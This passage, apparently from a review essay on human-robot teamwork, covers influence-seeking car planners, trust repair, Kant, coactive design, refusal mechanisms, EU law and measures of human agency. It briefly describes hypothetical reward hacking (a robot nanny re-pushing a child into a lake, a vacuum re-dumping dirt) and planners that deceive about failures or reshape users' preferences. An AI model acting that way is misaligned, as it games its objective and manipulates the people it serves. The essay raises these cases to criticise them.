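The influence cost is low when the driver is uncertain what the car will do, and the trust cost is low when she can tell that it will accommodate her. The number β sets the balance between the two, and an adaptive version of the planner switches it between 0 and 1 from one encounter to the next. The planner switches to influence when the car has succeeded in fewer than three of its last five merges, or when the driver seems to expect the car to yield. Neither goal may override the separate requirements to avoid collisions and complete the merge.

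Thirty people with a steering wheel and pedals each drove through 20 simulated merges with every version:

| | Trust only | Adaptive | Influence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trusted this AV to behave safely", median out of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "I felt comfortable", median out of 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The adaptive car got drivers to give way about as well as the influence-only car (p = 0.811), and Mun and colleagues describe it as preserving trust. Trust was higher than with the influence-only car, but the median rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and people found the two cars equally tense to drive beside.

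They also argue that the influence comes from unpredictability, not assertiveness. In simulation, a car that was assertive but predictable held its place no better than one that always yielded. But the researchers programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after a period of certainty, so the result largely follows from that assumption. They did not test the assertive, predictable car with people. Such a test would be worthwhile, because a car that openly claims its turn might hold its place without making drivers uncertain.

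Designers can make trust a goal in itself. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people's trust in a delivery robot changed after it failed. A long explanation worked best for repairing low trust, while denial worked best for preventing trust from falling. The researchers plan to use their model to build an optimal policy for managing trust. Based on these estimates, a policy aimed only at high trust would choose denial when a trusted robot fails, even if the robot was at fault. People would then rely on the robot more than its record justifies. A better goal would be trust that matches the robot's reliability.

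A planner might also change what a person wants. The assistance game leaves this out because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. Suppose instead that θ could change, and that the fitter prefers solid oak legs but pine legs are easier for the arm to handle. Software rewarded for satisfying the preferences she held at the end of the month could do well by delaying every oak leg until she came to prefer pine. Her satisfaction would then not show whether the software had served her. Designers would have to decide whether her earlier or later preference counts, and they couldn't use the later one to justify their choice if the software had produced it.

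### Using people merely as means

The best-known objection to planning through people comes from Immanuel Kant. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. A planner has no duties, so the principle applies to the people who choose its objective and deploy it.

Using someone as a means is ordinary and often harmless. A customer uses the fitter to get a table, and the fitter uses the customer to earn a living. On a common reading of Kant, a person uses someone *merely* as a means by involving her in a plan that she has no chance to accept or refuse. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. The lender can't agree to the man's actual plan, because it works only if he doesn't know about it.

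This suggests testing whether a robot's plan would still work if the person knew about it. A false denial after a failed delivery would not work. A car that backs up to let a driver go first passes easily, and so does a price list. But a car that cuts in front of a driver also passes, since she would brake even if she had read the planner's code. Many drivers would also brake for a car they knew was deliberately unpredictable, because knowing that doesn't tell them what it will do next. If anything is wrong in these cases, it is the pressure on the driver, who gives way because the alternative is a collision.

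A second question is therefore whether she can refuse at a price she could reasonably be expected to pay. Consent, pay and the power to refuse all bear on this, in different ways:

- Consent covers what the person could reasonably expect. The fitter agreed to let software assign her legs to bolt, and anyone who drives accepts that other cars will merge. Neither has thereby agreed to experiments on how she reacts to delays.
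- Pay gives the fitter a share in the benefit, which the driver who brakes doesn't get. It can make tedious work fair, but a wage doesn't make it acceptable to deceive her.
- The power to refuse matters most when the planner's picture of the person is wrong. It is worth little if the software can overrule her, as the allocator with the Cancel button could.

The argument can't be that all influence without consent is wrong. If a car blocks a lane to stop a driver from heading into floodwater, she hasn't agreed to it and can't easily refuse, yet few people would object. The usual defence is that she would agree if she knew what the car's sensors had detected. That defence is easy to abuse, since designers can claim that a driver would agree to almost anything that shortens the average journey. It is much stronger when the car's action benefits the person whose behaviour it changes.

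### Two replies

Employers have long scheduled people as resources. A rota lists names, hours and skills, and few workers feel degraded by it, which suggests that describing people by their capacities is not wrong in itself. But a worker with an ordinary rota can usually complain to the manager who wrote it, swap a shift, or quit. An employer who replaces the manager with an automated allocator may remove the person the worker could have argued with. The comparison with rotas therefore supports scheduling people and robots in the same way only if workers keep these options.

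The other reply is that any safe planner has to predict how people will react. Sadigh and colleagues point out that a car affects other drivers whether or not its software takes this into account. A car that ignores its influence may brake in a way that startles the driver behind, which is not respectful. Drivers also try to influence the car. In the study by Mun and colleagues, people increasingly took advantage of the version that always yielded, which would have been at the expense of any passenger.

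This reply works against a ban on modelling people's reactions, but it doesn't show that a planner may use those reactions in any way that increases its reward. Designers can use the predictions to reject every plan that would force someone to brake hard, or to search for the plan whose effect on that person brings the most reward. In practice these uses overlap, because even a planner with strict limits will choose the most rewarding plan that remains, and that plan may well depend on somebody giving way. Limiting what the car may do to people and including the burden on them in its reward function would reduce the problem, though somebody still has to set the limits and decide how much that burden counts.

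### Rewards that leave out blame

Adding people's costs to the reward may still not be enough, because the reward can leave out how a situation came about. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) gives the example of a robot nanny beside a lake. The robot gets 0.5 when it has rescued a child and −0.2 when the child is in the water. If the child falls in and the robot rescues them, the total is 0.3. If the robot then pushes the child back in and rescues them again, the total rises to 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a similar textbook case, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

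Taking an average instead of a total removes the incentive to push but gives no reason against it, since both histories score 0.15. Yun and colleagues therefore try a function that ignores the starting situation, which the robot did not cause, and counts only later bad states. A single rescue then scores 0, while the history with the push scores −0.1.

| History | Total | Average | Blame-based score |
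|---|---|---|---|
| Child in water, rescued | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Child in water, rescued, pushed in, rescued | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 |

The new function gives a robot that has so far done nothing for a child in the water the same score, 0, as one that has rescued the child. Going home and leaving the child there scores −0.15, so the robot has a reason to stay by the lake but none to go in. Yun and colleagues present their work as preliminary, and none of their three functions has all the properties they want.

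Their argument applies to utilities attached to states, as in many standard models. It is weaker against the assistance game, because the reward there can also depend on actions. A parent's θ could include a strong objection to pushing children into lakes. But the robot would have to learn of that objection, and a list of bad actions would not fully capture blame, since pushing a child into a lake may be right if her clothes are on fire. Yun and colleagues note that blame also depends on what caused the harm, what was permitted and what the agent intended.

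The same gap matters for the cars. A planner that scores only the vehicles' final positions gives the same score to a lane change the driver chose and one the planner's car forced on her by blocking her way. To distinguish them, its designers would have to include the car's role in causing the lane change. Investigators would want the same information if she were injured.

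## How can a system be designed around what people and robots need from each other?

Limits on a planner can protect people from the worst treatment, but the fitter also needs ordinary help from the arm, such as a warning before it jolts the table top. The arm, in turn, needs her to do things such as give it a sound leg to place. Some researchers build the whole design around needs like these. They call it interdependence when what one member can do depends on what another does, knows or shows.

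### People and machines as one unit

The general idea comes from Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who propose studying people and machines together as a "joint cognitive system" and judging that system by whether it keeps control of its work when conditions change. They doubt that most work can be split cleanly into separate parts, which function allocation requires engineers to do before they can assign any of it.

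Suppose one bracket in 30 arrives slightly bent. The arm tries three times, backing off each time it meets resistance, before it reports a fault. The fitter could see the problem at once, but she can't tell that the arm is on its second try. A light that comes on when the arm meets resistance would solve this. A designer who only compared the abilities of the fitter and the arm would not think to add the light, because it makes neither of them better at their own job.

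Analysts have to decide what to include in the joint system based on the purpose of their study. They can study the jolts by looking only at the fitter and the arm, but to explain why she rushes the final check, they may also have to include the manager who sets the quota. This makes the idea flexible, but it also lets an analyst leave out the manager because including them would be inconvenient.

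A joint system can also perform well in ways that harm one of its members. If the workshop copes with every bad batch of timber because the fitter works through her breaks, it keeps control of production, and an analyst who looks only at the system's performance would find no problem.

### A list of needs

The Fitts list compared people with machines ability by ability. In reply, *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) presented an "un-Fitts list" of what people and machines need from each other. A simplified version follows.

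| | Machines have little of it, so they need people to | People have plenty of it, but they make machines to |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to context | Keep them suited to the context | Keep people informed of events |
| Recognition of changes and anomalies | Stabilise them when the world changes | Correct perceptions that people get indirectly |
| Adaptability | Repair their categories | Bring about improvements as situations change |
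| Awareness that a model of the world is itself in the world | Keep the model in line with reality | Run people's models of the world |

The third row might apply when a supplier changes the shape of the table legs. If the arm's software recognises four kinds of leg, somebody has to add a fifth. The fitter needs help too, because she can't feel whether a bolt inside a socket is tight, but she can use a sensor to check.

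The list understates people's limits, such as the errors of a fitter who gets one leg in 50 wrong. The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited also show that people are bad at noticing rare changes. Like the Fitts list, this list is becoming outdated. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues expected the asymmetry between people and machines to last for the foreseeable future, but newer systems that revise their own approach have already weakened it.

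The format will last longer than the entries, because designers will still need to know who depends on whom when abilities change. For example, if the arm becomes better than the fitter at recognising new kinds of leg, designers can rewrite the third row so that the arm informs her.

### Coactive design

The un-Fitts list is too general for an engineer to build from. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tried to solve this problem with a method for finding the needs in a particular job and turning them into specifications.

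Johnson and colleagues start from capacity, which covers everything a team member needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources such as battery life. A member who lacks some of it has a hard dependence on somebody else. In a soft dependence, the member could manage alone but does better with help, such as a colleague mentioning that she is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft dependences well often separates great teams from good ones, but they did not measure this.

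Meeting one need can create another. For example, a guide dog can help a blind person find the way, but the person then needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

Three requirements follow for members who depend on one another:

- Observability: a member's relevant state, and what it knows about the task and surroundings, must be visible to the others, who must be able to interpret it.
- Predictability: its actions must be regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own.
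- Directability: others must be able to influence what it does, by a command or by something milder, such as a suggestion or a warning.

An earlier robot built by Terrence Fong shows all three. It could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive over one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The picture made the obstacle observable, the answer directed the robot, and the person could count on the robot to ask. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

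Johnson and colleagues apply the requirements to both people and robots. For example, the arm may need to detect the fitter's hands, anticipate her next move and prompt her to let go. Their method is compatible with describing people and robots in the same terms, but it conflicts with the design claim because it is based on the assumption that each member's work depends on the others in ways that a separate specification would miss.

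The three requirements barely address standing. An employer could make the fitter highly observable with cameras and highly directable with a headset, and the team might well run smoothly. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish a machine's self-sufficiency, which is what it can manage alone, from its self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. NASA managed its early Mars rovers closely from Earth, although they could have done more by themselves, because a mistake would have been so expensive. So even a robot's ability differs from its permission to act. Bradshaw and colleagues also hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate. This claim about standing doesn't follow from the three requirements.

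### An interdependence analysis for the workshop

The working tool of coactive design is a table. An engineer fills it in roughly like this:

1. Divide the job into steps and list the capacities each one requires, such as seeing a crack or lifting 30 kilograms.
2. List the possible arrangements, for instance the arm performing a step with the fitter's help, and the reverse.
3. Rate each performer. Green means able to do the step, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means none.
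4. Rate each possible helper on a different scale. Red means no help is possible, orange that the performer can't do without it, yellow that it makes the work more reliable, and green that it makes the work more efficient.
5. Choose which of these relationships to support, and write down who must observe, predict or direct what.
6. Choose a mechanism for each, then check what it does to the others.

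Here is a shortened version for the table workshop, with invented ratings.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | What each must see or be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a leg for cracks | Fitter yellow, arm red | Arm turns the leg under a lamp (yellow) | Fitter: which leg the arm will take next. Arm: which legs she has rejected |
| Place and bolt a leg | Fitter yellow, arm yellow | Fitter steadies the top (yellow); arm tests her bolts (yellow) | Fitter: when a jolt is coming, and which bolts are loose. Arm: whether she has hold of the top |
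| Turn the table over | Fitter orange, arm green | Arm takes the weight (orange); fitter clears the bench (green) | Fitter: where the table will swing. Arm: whether her hands are clear |
| Check that the table stands level | Fitter yellow, arm red | Arm presses on each corner (green) | Fitter: which legs gave trouble. Arm: when to press |

The first row shows a hard dependence that was not visible in the workshop's time and error records. The arm can place a leg but can't see a crack, so it may place a cracked one whenever it works without her. The workshop can fix this without software by having her inspect the legs before they go on the arm's rack and throw the bad ones in a bin.

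The second row finally records her habit of steadying the table top. The arm could beep one second before each jolt so she could time her grip. The beep would also make the arm easier to replace. If the specification requires any arm to beep one second before it jolts, she can keep using the same cue even when a new arm jolts at a different moment. By finding interactions like this one, engineers can make some parts more interchangeable.

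Step 6 matters because even a beep has side effects. If the arm puts two bolts in each of a table's four legs, and every bolt causes a jolt, she hears eight beeps per table and may have stopped noticing them by the afternoon. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and tell designers to aim for enough of each requirement to support the relationships they have chosen.

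### What the experiments compared

Two years before publishing the full method, the same group tested what happens when a machine becomes more autonomous without any of this support. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), 24 students each played a computer game with a software agent. Player and agent moved through nine rooms, collecting coloured blocks and delivering them in a set order. Neither could see the other, or any blocks outside the room it was in.

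Every student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered each of the agent's actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some of these actions into single commands. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour. At the highest, the student gave one command to achieve the goal, and the agent did the rest. The agent never made a mistake in its own work, and it told the student only when it had finished a task.

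As the agent's autonomy rose, students found it less demanding to manage but had more trouble knowing what it was doing or would do next. At the highest level, the agent blocked students from entering rooms most often, and student and agent wasted more time holding blocks of the same colour. Most students (63 per cent) thought the team did best at the third level, and only 17 per cent chose the highest.

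The evidence that the team did worse at the highest level is weak. Average completion times were longer there than at the third level, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The paper also points out that 83 per cent of students were not fastest at the highest level. With four levels, we would expect 75 per cent if the level made no difference, and chance alone would produce 83 per cent or more about a quarter of the time. Five of the ten blocks lost in the experiment were lost at the highest level, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

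More importantly, the experiment left out support for interdependence at all four levels. It shows that autonomy can make an agent harder to follow and that people may prefer a less autonomous one, but not how well the most autonomous agent would have done if it had told the student which block it was carrying. That condition would have been easy to add, and it would have provided the comparison that matters most for coactive design.

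A 2013 robotics contest also provides evidence for coactive design. The US defence research agency DARPA had teams remotely operate a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose and open a valve. Of the 26 teams that qualified, the one that used coactive design came first with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up got 39.

One part of its work comes close to the missing comparison. The engineers first recorded a successful grasp of the hose as a script and had the robot replay it. The replay failed many times because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to. They then let the operator step through the script and see each action beforehand, but the operator still had to start again after any failure. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

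The team used 50 scripts during the five hose runs, and half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused a script nine times to check on it and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts failed, but the team recovered each time. An option can matter a great deal even if people rarely use it. Operators gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1 per cent through the old joint-by-joint controls. Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without the old controls.

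The team changed its scripting because of its own failures, and it published no success rates for the earlier versions. The competition wasn't a controlled comparison either, since the teams also differed in skill, money and walking software. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without their method. Still, the winning team had an operator who interrupted the robot about 16 times a run, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every human intervention is a loss.

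### Four ways to refuse

Directability usually means that a person can redirect a robot. The fitter may also need to refuse the software's requests, and engineers can allow for this with a penalty in the software's calculations, a veto, a stop or an appeal.

Suppose the workshop finishes a table every ten minutes, and the fitter refuses to fasten a leg because she thinks it is cracked. The figures below are invented, but their order is realistic.

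| Form of refusal | What happens | Delay to this table | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The software adds a penalty and reassigns the step | About a second | Almost none |
| Veto | Nobody may fit the leg, so she fetches another | 1 minute | 0.1 tables |
| Stop | All work halts until someone has inspected and restarted the cell | 5 minutes | 0.5 tables |
| Appeal | The table is set aside for a supervisor while work continues on the next | 20 minutes | 0.3 tables, plus the supervisor's time |

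Lamon and colleagues' Cancel button allows the first kind of refusal. This kind hardly slows production, but it may not prevent the cracked leg from being attached to the table.

A veto settles the matter, but its scope must be defined carefully. If she can veto only her own assignment, the robot arm can still fit the leg, whereas a veto on the leg itself prevents anyone from fitting it. A veto is much more disruptive when there is no alternative. If there were no spare legs in the building, the table would have to wait for the next delivery.

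A stop suits immediate danger, when there is no time to specify what is wrong. But it also halts work unrelated to the problem, and it isn't always safe. If a robot arm freezes while lowering a table onto someone's hand, that person needs it to move. Many robots can also stop themselves, for example when a sensor detects that a person is too close to an arm.

An appeal is the only one of the four that lets her reasons affect the decision, such as that the whole batch of legs came from wet timber. It is also the slowest, and does little good if the supervisor always puts the schedule first. A workshop could combine a stop for danger, a veto for suspect parts, and an appeal for when the manager thinks she is rejecting too many.

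Refusals can be worthwhile even when most of them are mistaken. Suppose selling a table with a cracked leg costs the owner as much in refunds and claims as losing 100 tables. A stop costs half a table, so it pays for itself if more than one refusal in 200 is correct. A veto pays for itself if more than one in 1,000 is correct. An owner who removes the stop button because the fitter is usually wrong has probably not compared the cost of the stops with the cost of selling cracked tables.

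But this calculation counts only the owner's losses. If she refuses a task because it hurts her wrist, the owner may lose output and gain nothing. Whether she may refuse anyway depends on her standing, which a designer can't work out from production figures. And if the workshop pays by the table, each refusal lowers her wages, so a veto does her little good if she can't afford to use it.

### What standards ask for

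Designers of human-robot systems often work from written requirements. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, July 2026) sorts 361 of these, drawn from 14 sources, into six broad categories and 21 narrower ones. The sources include standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization. The researchers, from NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, then tested the scheme on 448 further requirements from 19 other sources.

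In the first collection, 51 of the requirements for sharing information concern showing people the robot's data, status or mode, and only five concern what the robot should learn about the person. In the second, the counts are 56 and 14. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that existing standards prioritise the system's functions over modelling the person as an active teammate. In the terms of coactive design, the standards mostly make the robot observable to the person and do much less to make the person observable to the robot.

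Requirements about letting people override or shut down a robot are also rare, with 11 in the first collection and four in the second. Only one of the 448 covers recovery from failure. Mavridou and colleagues regard this as a gap, because a team most needs clear rules at these moments.

Counts are a crude measure, since one strict rule that every robot must have a stop button may protect people better than ten vague ones. The sources were mainly Western and in English, and some were research papers with no binding force. But the pattern was similar in both collections, and the five experts the researchers interviewed also thought the robot's model of the person lacked detail.

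Adding requirements about people would not necessarily improve the fitter's position. Many of the missing requirements concern monitoring, and one existing example requires the autonomous teammate to monitor the actions and performance of its human teammates. A robot arm could use that information to slow down when the fitter is tired, but a manager could equally use it to discipline her for being tired. The experts also questioned the assumption that people should always control robots and never the reverse, and mentioned emergencies in which the robot might have to guide or temporarily overrule someone. A workshop could meet all of these requirements and still give the fitter no way to refuse an assignment.

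### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with authority more directly. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements overlap a good deal with observability and directability.

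Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Software that learns from the fitter's speed and refusals could well qualify. A simple optimisation program might not, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and solving a fixed set of equations may not count as inference.

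Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most such systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to other EU safety laws.

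Even then, the fitter may not be the person with the power to override. Article 14 gives that power to whoever is assigned to oversee the system, and in the workshop this could be a manager in an office. The fitter would then be entitled, as a worker affected by the system, to information and, under Article 86, to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect her. An older law, Directive 89/391/EEC, bars employers from penalising workers who leave their workstation in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, but this does not cover a leg that might break in a customer's kitchen.

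The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests that awareness won't be enough, since it doesn't make a manager better at staying attentive or checking the assignments.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) comes closer to a right of appeal. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise paid work such as food delivery, so it does not cover the table workshop. It might cover people who work through RentAHuman in the EU, if RentAHuman organises their work rather than merely listing offers.

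Article 10 requires platforms to have enough competent people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the authority to override decisions and be protected from dismissal for doing so. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person they can discuss it with. They can also ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation.

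Waiting two weeks for a review may be reasonable when an account is suspended, but it doesn't help a courier who thinks tonight's route is unsafe. The review comes after the event, so it can't replace a veto or a stop. However, it can address the rule behind a decision. If many couriers challenge the same kind of route, the platform has a reason to change how its software assigns those routes.

### Is the analysis worth the work?

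Engineers may reasonably complain that interdependence analysis is laborious and doesn't produce an optimal allocation. With two workers, each step needs at least four ratings, because there are two possible arrangements and each needs a rating for the performer and one for the helper. Lamon and colleagues' assembly task has 19 actions, so it would need 76. The number of ratings grows with the square of the number of workers, so ten workers would need 1,900, and more if each action requires several capacities. Engineers also have to revise the table as the design changes.

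Those 76 ratings are still fewer than the 722 costs an allocator would need if each worker's cost depended on what the other was doing, and an experienced engineer can choose a colour for each rating without timing anyone. The analysis may also save development work. In the DARPA contest, the table showed that the operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't spend any of its nine months teaching the robot to do it. But this is the team's own account, and nobody timed a rival team using another method.

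The complaint about optimality is correct. The table uses colors, which can't be added together, and it doesn't show which relationships deserve support. Johnson and colleagues concede that choosing the mechanisms will probably remain "more of an art than a science". Two competent engineers could fill in the same table and build different workshops.

However, an allocator's plan is only as good as the costs it is given. In the earlier example, the lowest-cost plan had the fitter fastening one leg while the arm placed another, at a total of 55, compared with 70 for the swap. Suppose the arm jolts the top when it places a leg, but not when it fastens one, and a jolt adds 25 in rework unless the fitter is free to steady the top. She can't steady it while she is fastening a leg, so that plan really costs 80, which is more than the swap.

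An engineer who had filled in the table would have known to measure that interaction. The workshop could then add the 25 to the arm's cost whenever the fitter is busy and run the allocation software as before. Engineers would use the analysis to find the few interactions that matter and the software to calculate the allocation. If the fitter and the arm worked at separate benches and shared only a parts bin, a quick look at the bin would probably be enough, and the full table would not be worth the time.

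## How much of a joint decision remains the person's own?

Even if an engineer corrects the allocator's costs, gives the fitter a veto and warns her before every jolt, she may still go along with the software almost every time. Whether the decisions are then hers depends partly on what one measures. One measure is decision authority, the recognised power to settle what is done. Another is her own report of how far she feels in control. A third is how much difference she made, calculated by comparing what the software proposed with what happened.

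These measures can give different results. A manager may have authority over a schedule that she signs without reading. A passenger who presses a disconnected "close doors" button in a lift may feel in control of the doors. An assistant with no authority may decide where the office party takes place by listing only one venue.

### Handing the schedule to a robot

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when people give up authority over who does which job. Each participant worked with a robot "co-leader" and a human assistant to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch, check and build each kit, but the robot could only fetch. Only one member could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting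 to fetch it, so a good schedule was hard to find.

The researchers recruited 24 people around a university campus, and each worked under three arrangements. In the first, the participant assigned all 16 jobs. In the second, the participant chose their own jobs and the robot divided up the rest. In the third, the robot assigned all of them. The robot set the order of the jobs in all three, so the participant never controlled the whole schedule.

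| Who assigned the jobs | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Gombolay and colleagues expected people to like the shared arrangement best, but participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign the jobs themselves. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Another, who disagreed, wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

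This is good evidence against assuming that people always want more say over their work, but weaker evidence that they don't mind having none. Participants with full authority spent about five minutes doing paperwork under time pressure to solve a puzzle that software solves well, and many people would rather receive a timetable than compile one. Several participants suggested that the robot assign the jobs and let the person override it, but nobody tested that arrangement. Overriding takes time only when somebody does it, so this arrangement might have kept most of the speed.

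Gombolay and colleagues point out that the participants were students and young professionals whose livelihoods the robot did not threaten, and that each worked with it for a single 90-minute session. Someone who had to follow the robot's assignments for years might care more about choosing her own tasks.

In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place as co-leader, with the same abilities and working speed. Participants felt that this co-leader understood, trusted and respected them more than the robot did. But the co-leader only pretended to work out the schedule with pen and paper, while an experimenter ran the robot's scheduling program and used its result. Participants who had handed over the assignment therefore thought a person was making it, when a program was. People's beliefs and feelings about who is in charge can be a poor guide to who determines the outcome.

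### How researchers measure the feeling of control

Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an outcome the sense of agency. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people to rate how much control they had. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* calls such an explicit answer a judgement of agency and distinguishes it from the feeling of agency, which people have before they reflect on what they did.

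Researchers often try to measure the feeling through intentional binding, which is people's tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In an invented example, the fitter presses a button and a beep follows 250 milliseconds later. If she perceives the press 20 milliseconds too late and the beep 50 milliseconds too early, the gap shrinks to 180 milliseconds, so the binding is 70 milliseconds. People also misjudge the timing of single events, so researchers compare her reports with ones she gives when she only presses the button or only hears the beep.

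Binding and people's explicit judgements of their own agency sometimes agree. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had people supervise an aircraft with different autopilot settings. Binding was strongly related to the level of automation, and it was also related to the explicit judgements.

Hildt's *What Sort of Robots Do We Want to Interact With* describes a 2020 experiment by Ciardo and colleagues in which people felt less control over the outcome of an action when they shared control with a robot. Something similar happens when people share control with one another, so the effect may come from sharing control itself.

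If binding measures a sense of agency, people can also feel agency over a robot's actions. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, had people report the timing of their own actions and those of the humanoid robot iCub. Binding occurred for the robot's actions too, and it was stronger in people who were already more inclined to attribute intentions to robots.

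More recently, Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had people press a button alone, with another person, or with a computer, using devices that let each partner feel the other's force. Binding did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In pairs of people, those who reported more agency also showed more binding, and this matched who led and who followed in their movements. There was no comparable relationship when the partner was a computer. The null result is a reason not to treat binding as a measure of how much control someone keeps when working with a machine, though it doesn't prove that the partner makes no difference.

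A different weakness of the ratings is that designers can raise them without giving the person any more say. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* suggests that people's sense of agency over a robot probably depends on whether it acts as they predict and performs as well as they expect. In an experiment it mentions, people steered a humanoid robot through a brain-computer interface. They felt more in control and steered faster when they heard footsteps in time with the robot's walk. But a workshop could make the arm's movements predictable without letting the fitter change any of them.

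Someone may also feel in control without guiding the details. The review of human-computer interaction describes work in which people's control over their movements stopped affecting their sense of agency once they controlled whether they reached the goal. A fitter who decides what kind of table to build might feel that the work is hers even if the robot arm makes most of the movements. That feeling would be reasonable, since she did choose the kind of table, but an investigator could learn very little from it about who decided to use a cracked leg.

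### Calculating the person's share

To measure influence, one can ask how well an outsider could predict the outcome from the machine's output alone. If the prediction is always right, the person has added nothing that the outsider needs to know about. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a formula:

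human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Entropy is the negative of the sum of p log₂ p over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result. Douer and Meyer call the share "causal responsibility", but it measures a contribution to outcomes and does not assign blame.

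Suppose the workshop installs a camera that inspects table legs and recommends accepting or rejecting each one. The fitter has the last word. After a bad delivery she rejects half the legs, so without the camera's recommendation an outsider would be as uncertain about each leg as about a coin toss. That uncertainty is 1 bit. Now suppose her decision matches the recommendation 90 per cent of the time, whichever way it goes. The remaining uncertainty is

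−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

and dividing by 1 gives a human share of 0.47.

| Her decision matches the camera | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The share is 0.47 even though she overrules the camera on only one leg in ten, because an outsider who knows the recommendation still doesn't know which legs she will overrule. That leaves nearly half the original uncertainty about her decisions.

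Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that selects targets for a human operator. In one version the operator must authorise each attack, and in the other the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. If one ignores time pressure, both versions give the operator the same share, because the formula depends only on how the outcomes relate to the machine's output. The share is low when the machine is much better than the operator at telling targets from other objects, even though the operator can always overrule it.

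However, the operator's share rises if operator and machine weigh errors differently. When the machine was three times as good as the operator at telling targets apart, the operator's share was under 10 per cent if both weighed errors alike and 40 to 50 per cent if they weighed them very differently. In the workshop, the camera's makers might set it to pass doubtful legs because timber is expensive, while the fitter would rather reject them. She would then often overrule the camera, even if it detected cracks better than she did.

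### What the share leaves out

The formula averages over many decisions, so it doesn't measure how much the fitter contributed to the one leg that broke. It also requires the relationship between person and machine to stay stable. If she trusts the camera more each month, a yearly average won't describe any particular month well. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model requires this stability and doesn't account for time.

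A more serious problem is that the formula can't distinguish following a machine from agreeing with it. Suppose the fitter and the camera each classify 95 per cent of the legs correctly, their errors are unrelated, and she never looks at the camera's screen. They will still agree on 90.5 per cent of the legs (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), and the formula gives her a share of about 0.45, even though the camera affected none of her decisions. Douer and Meyer describe the share as the person's "unique" contribution, which excludes anything that could also have been predicted from the camera's output.

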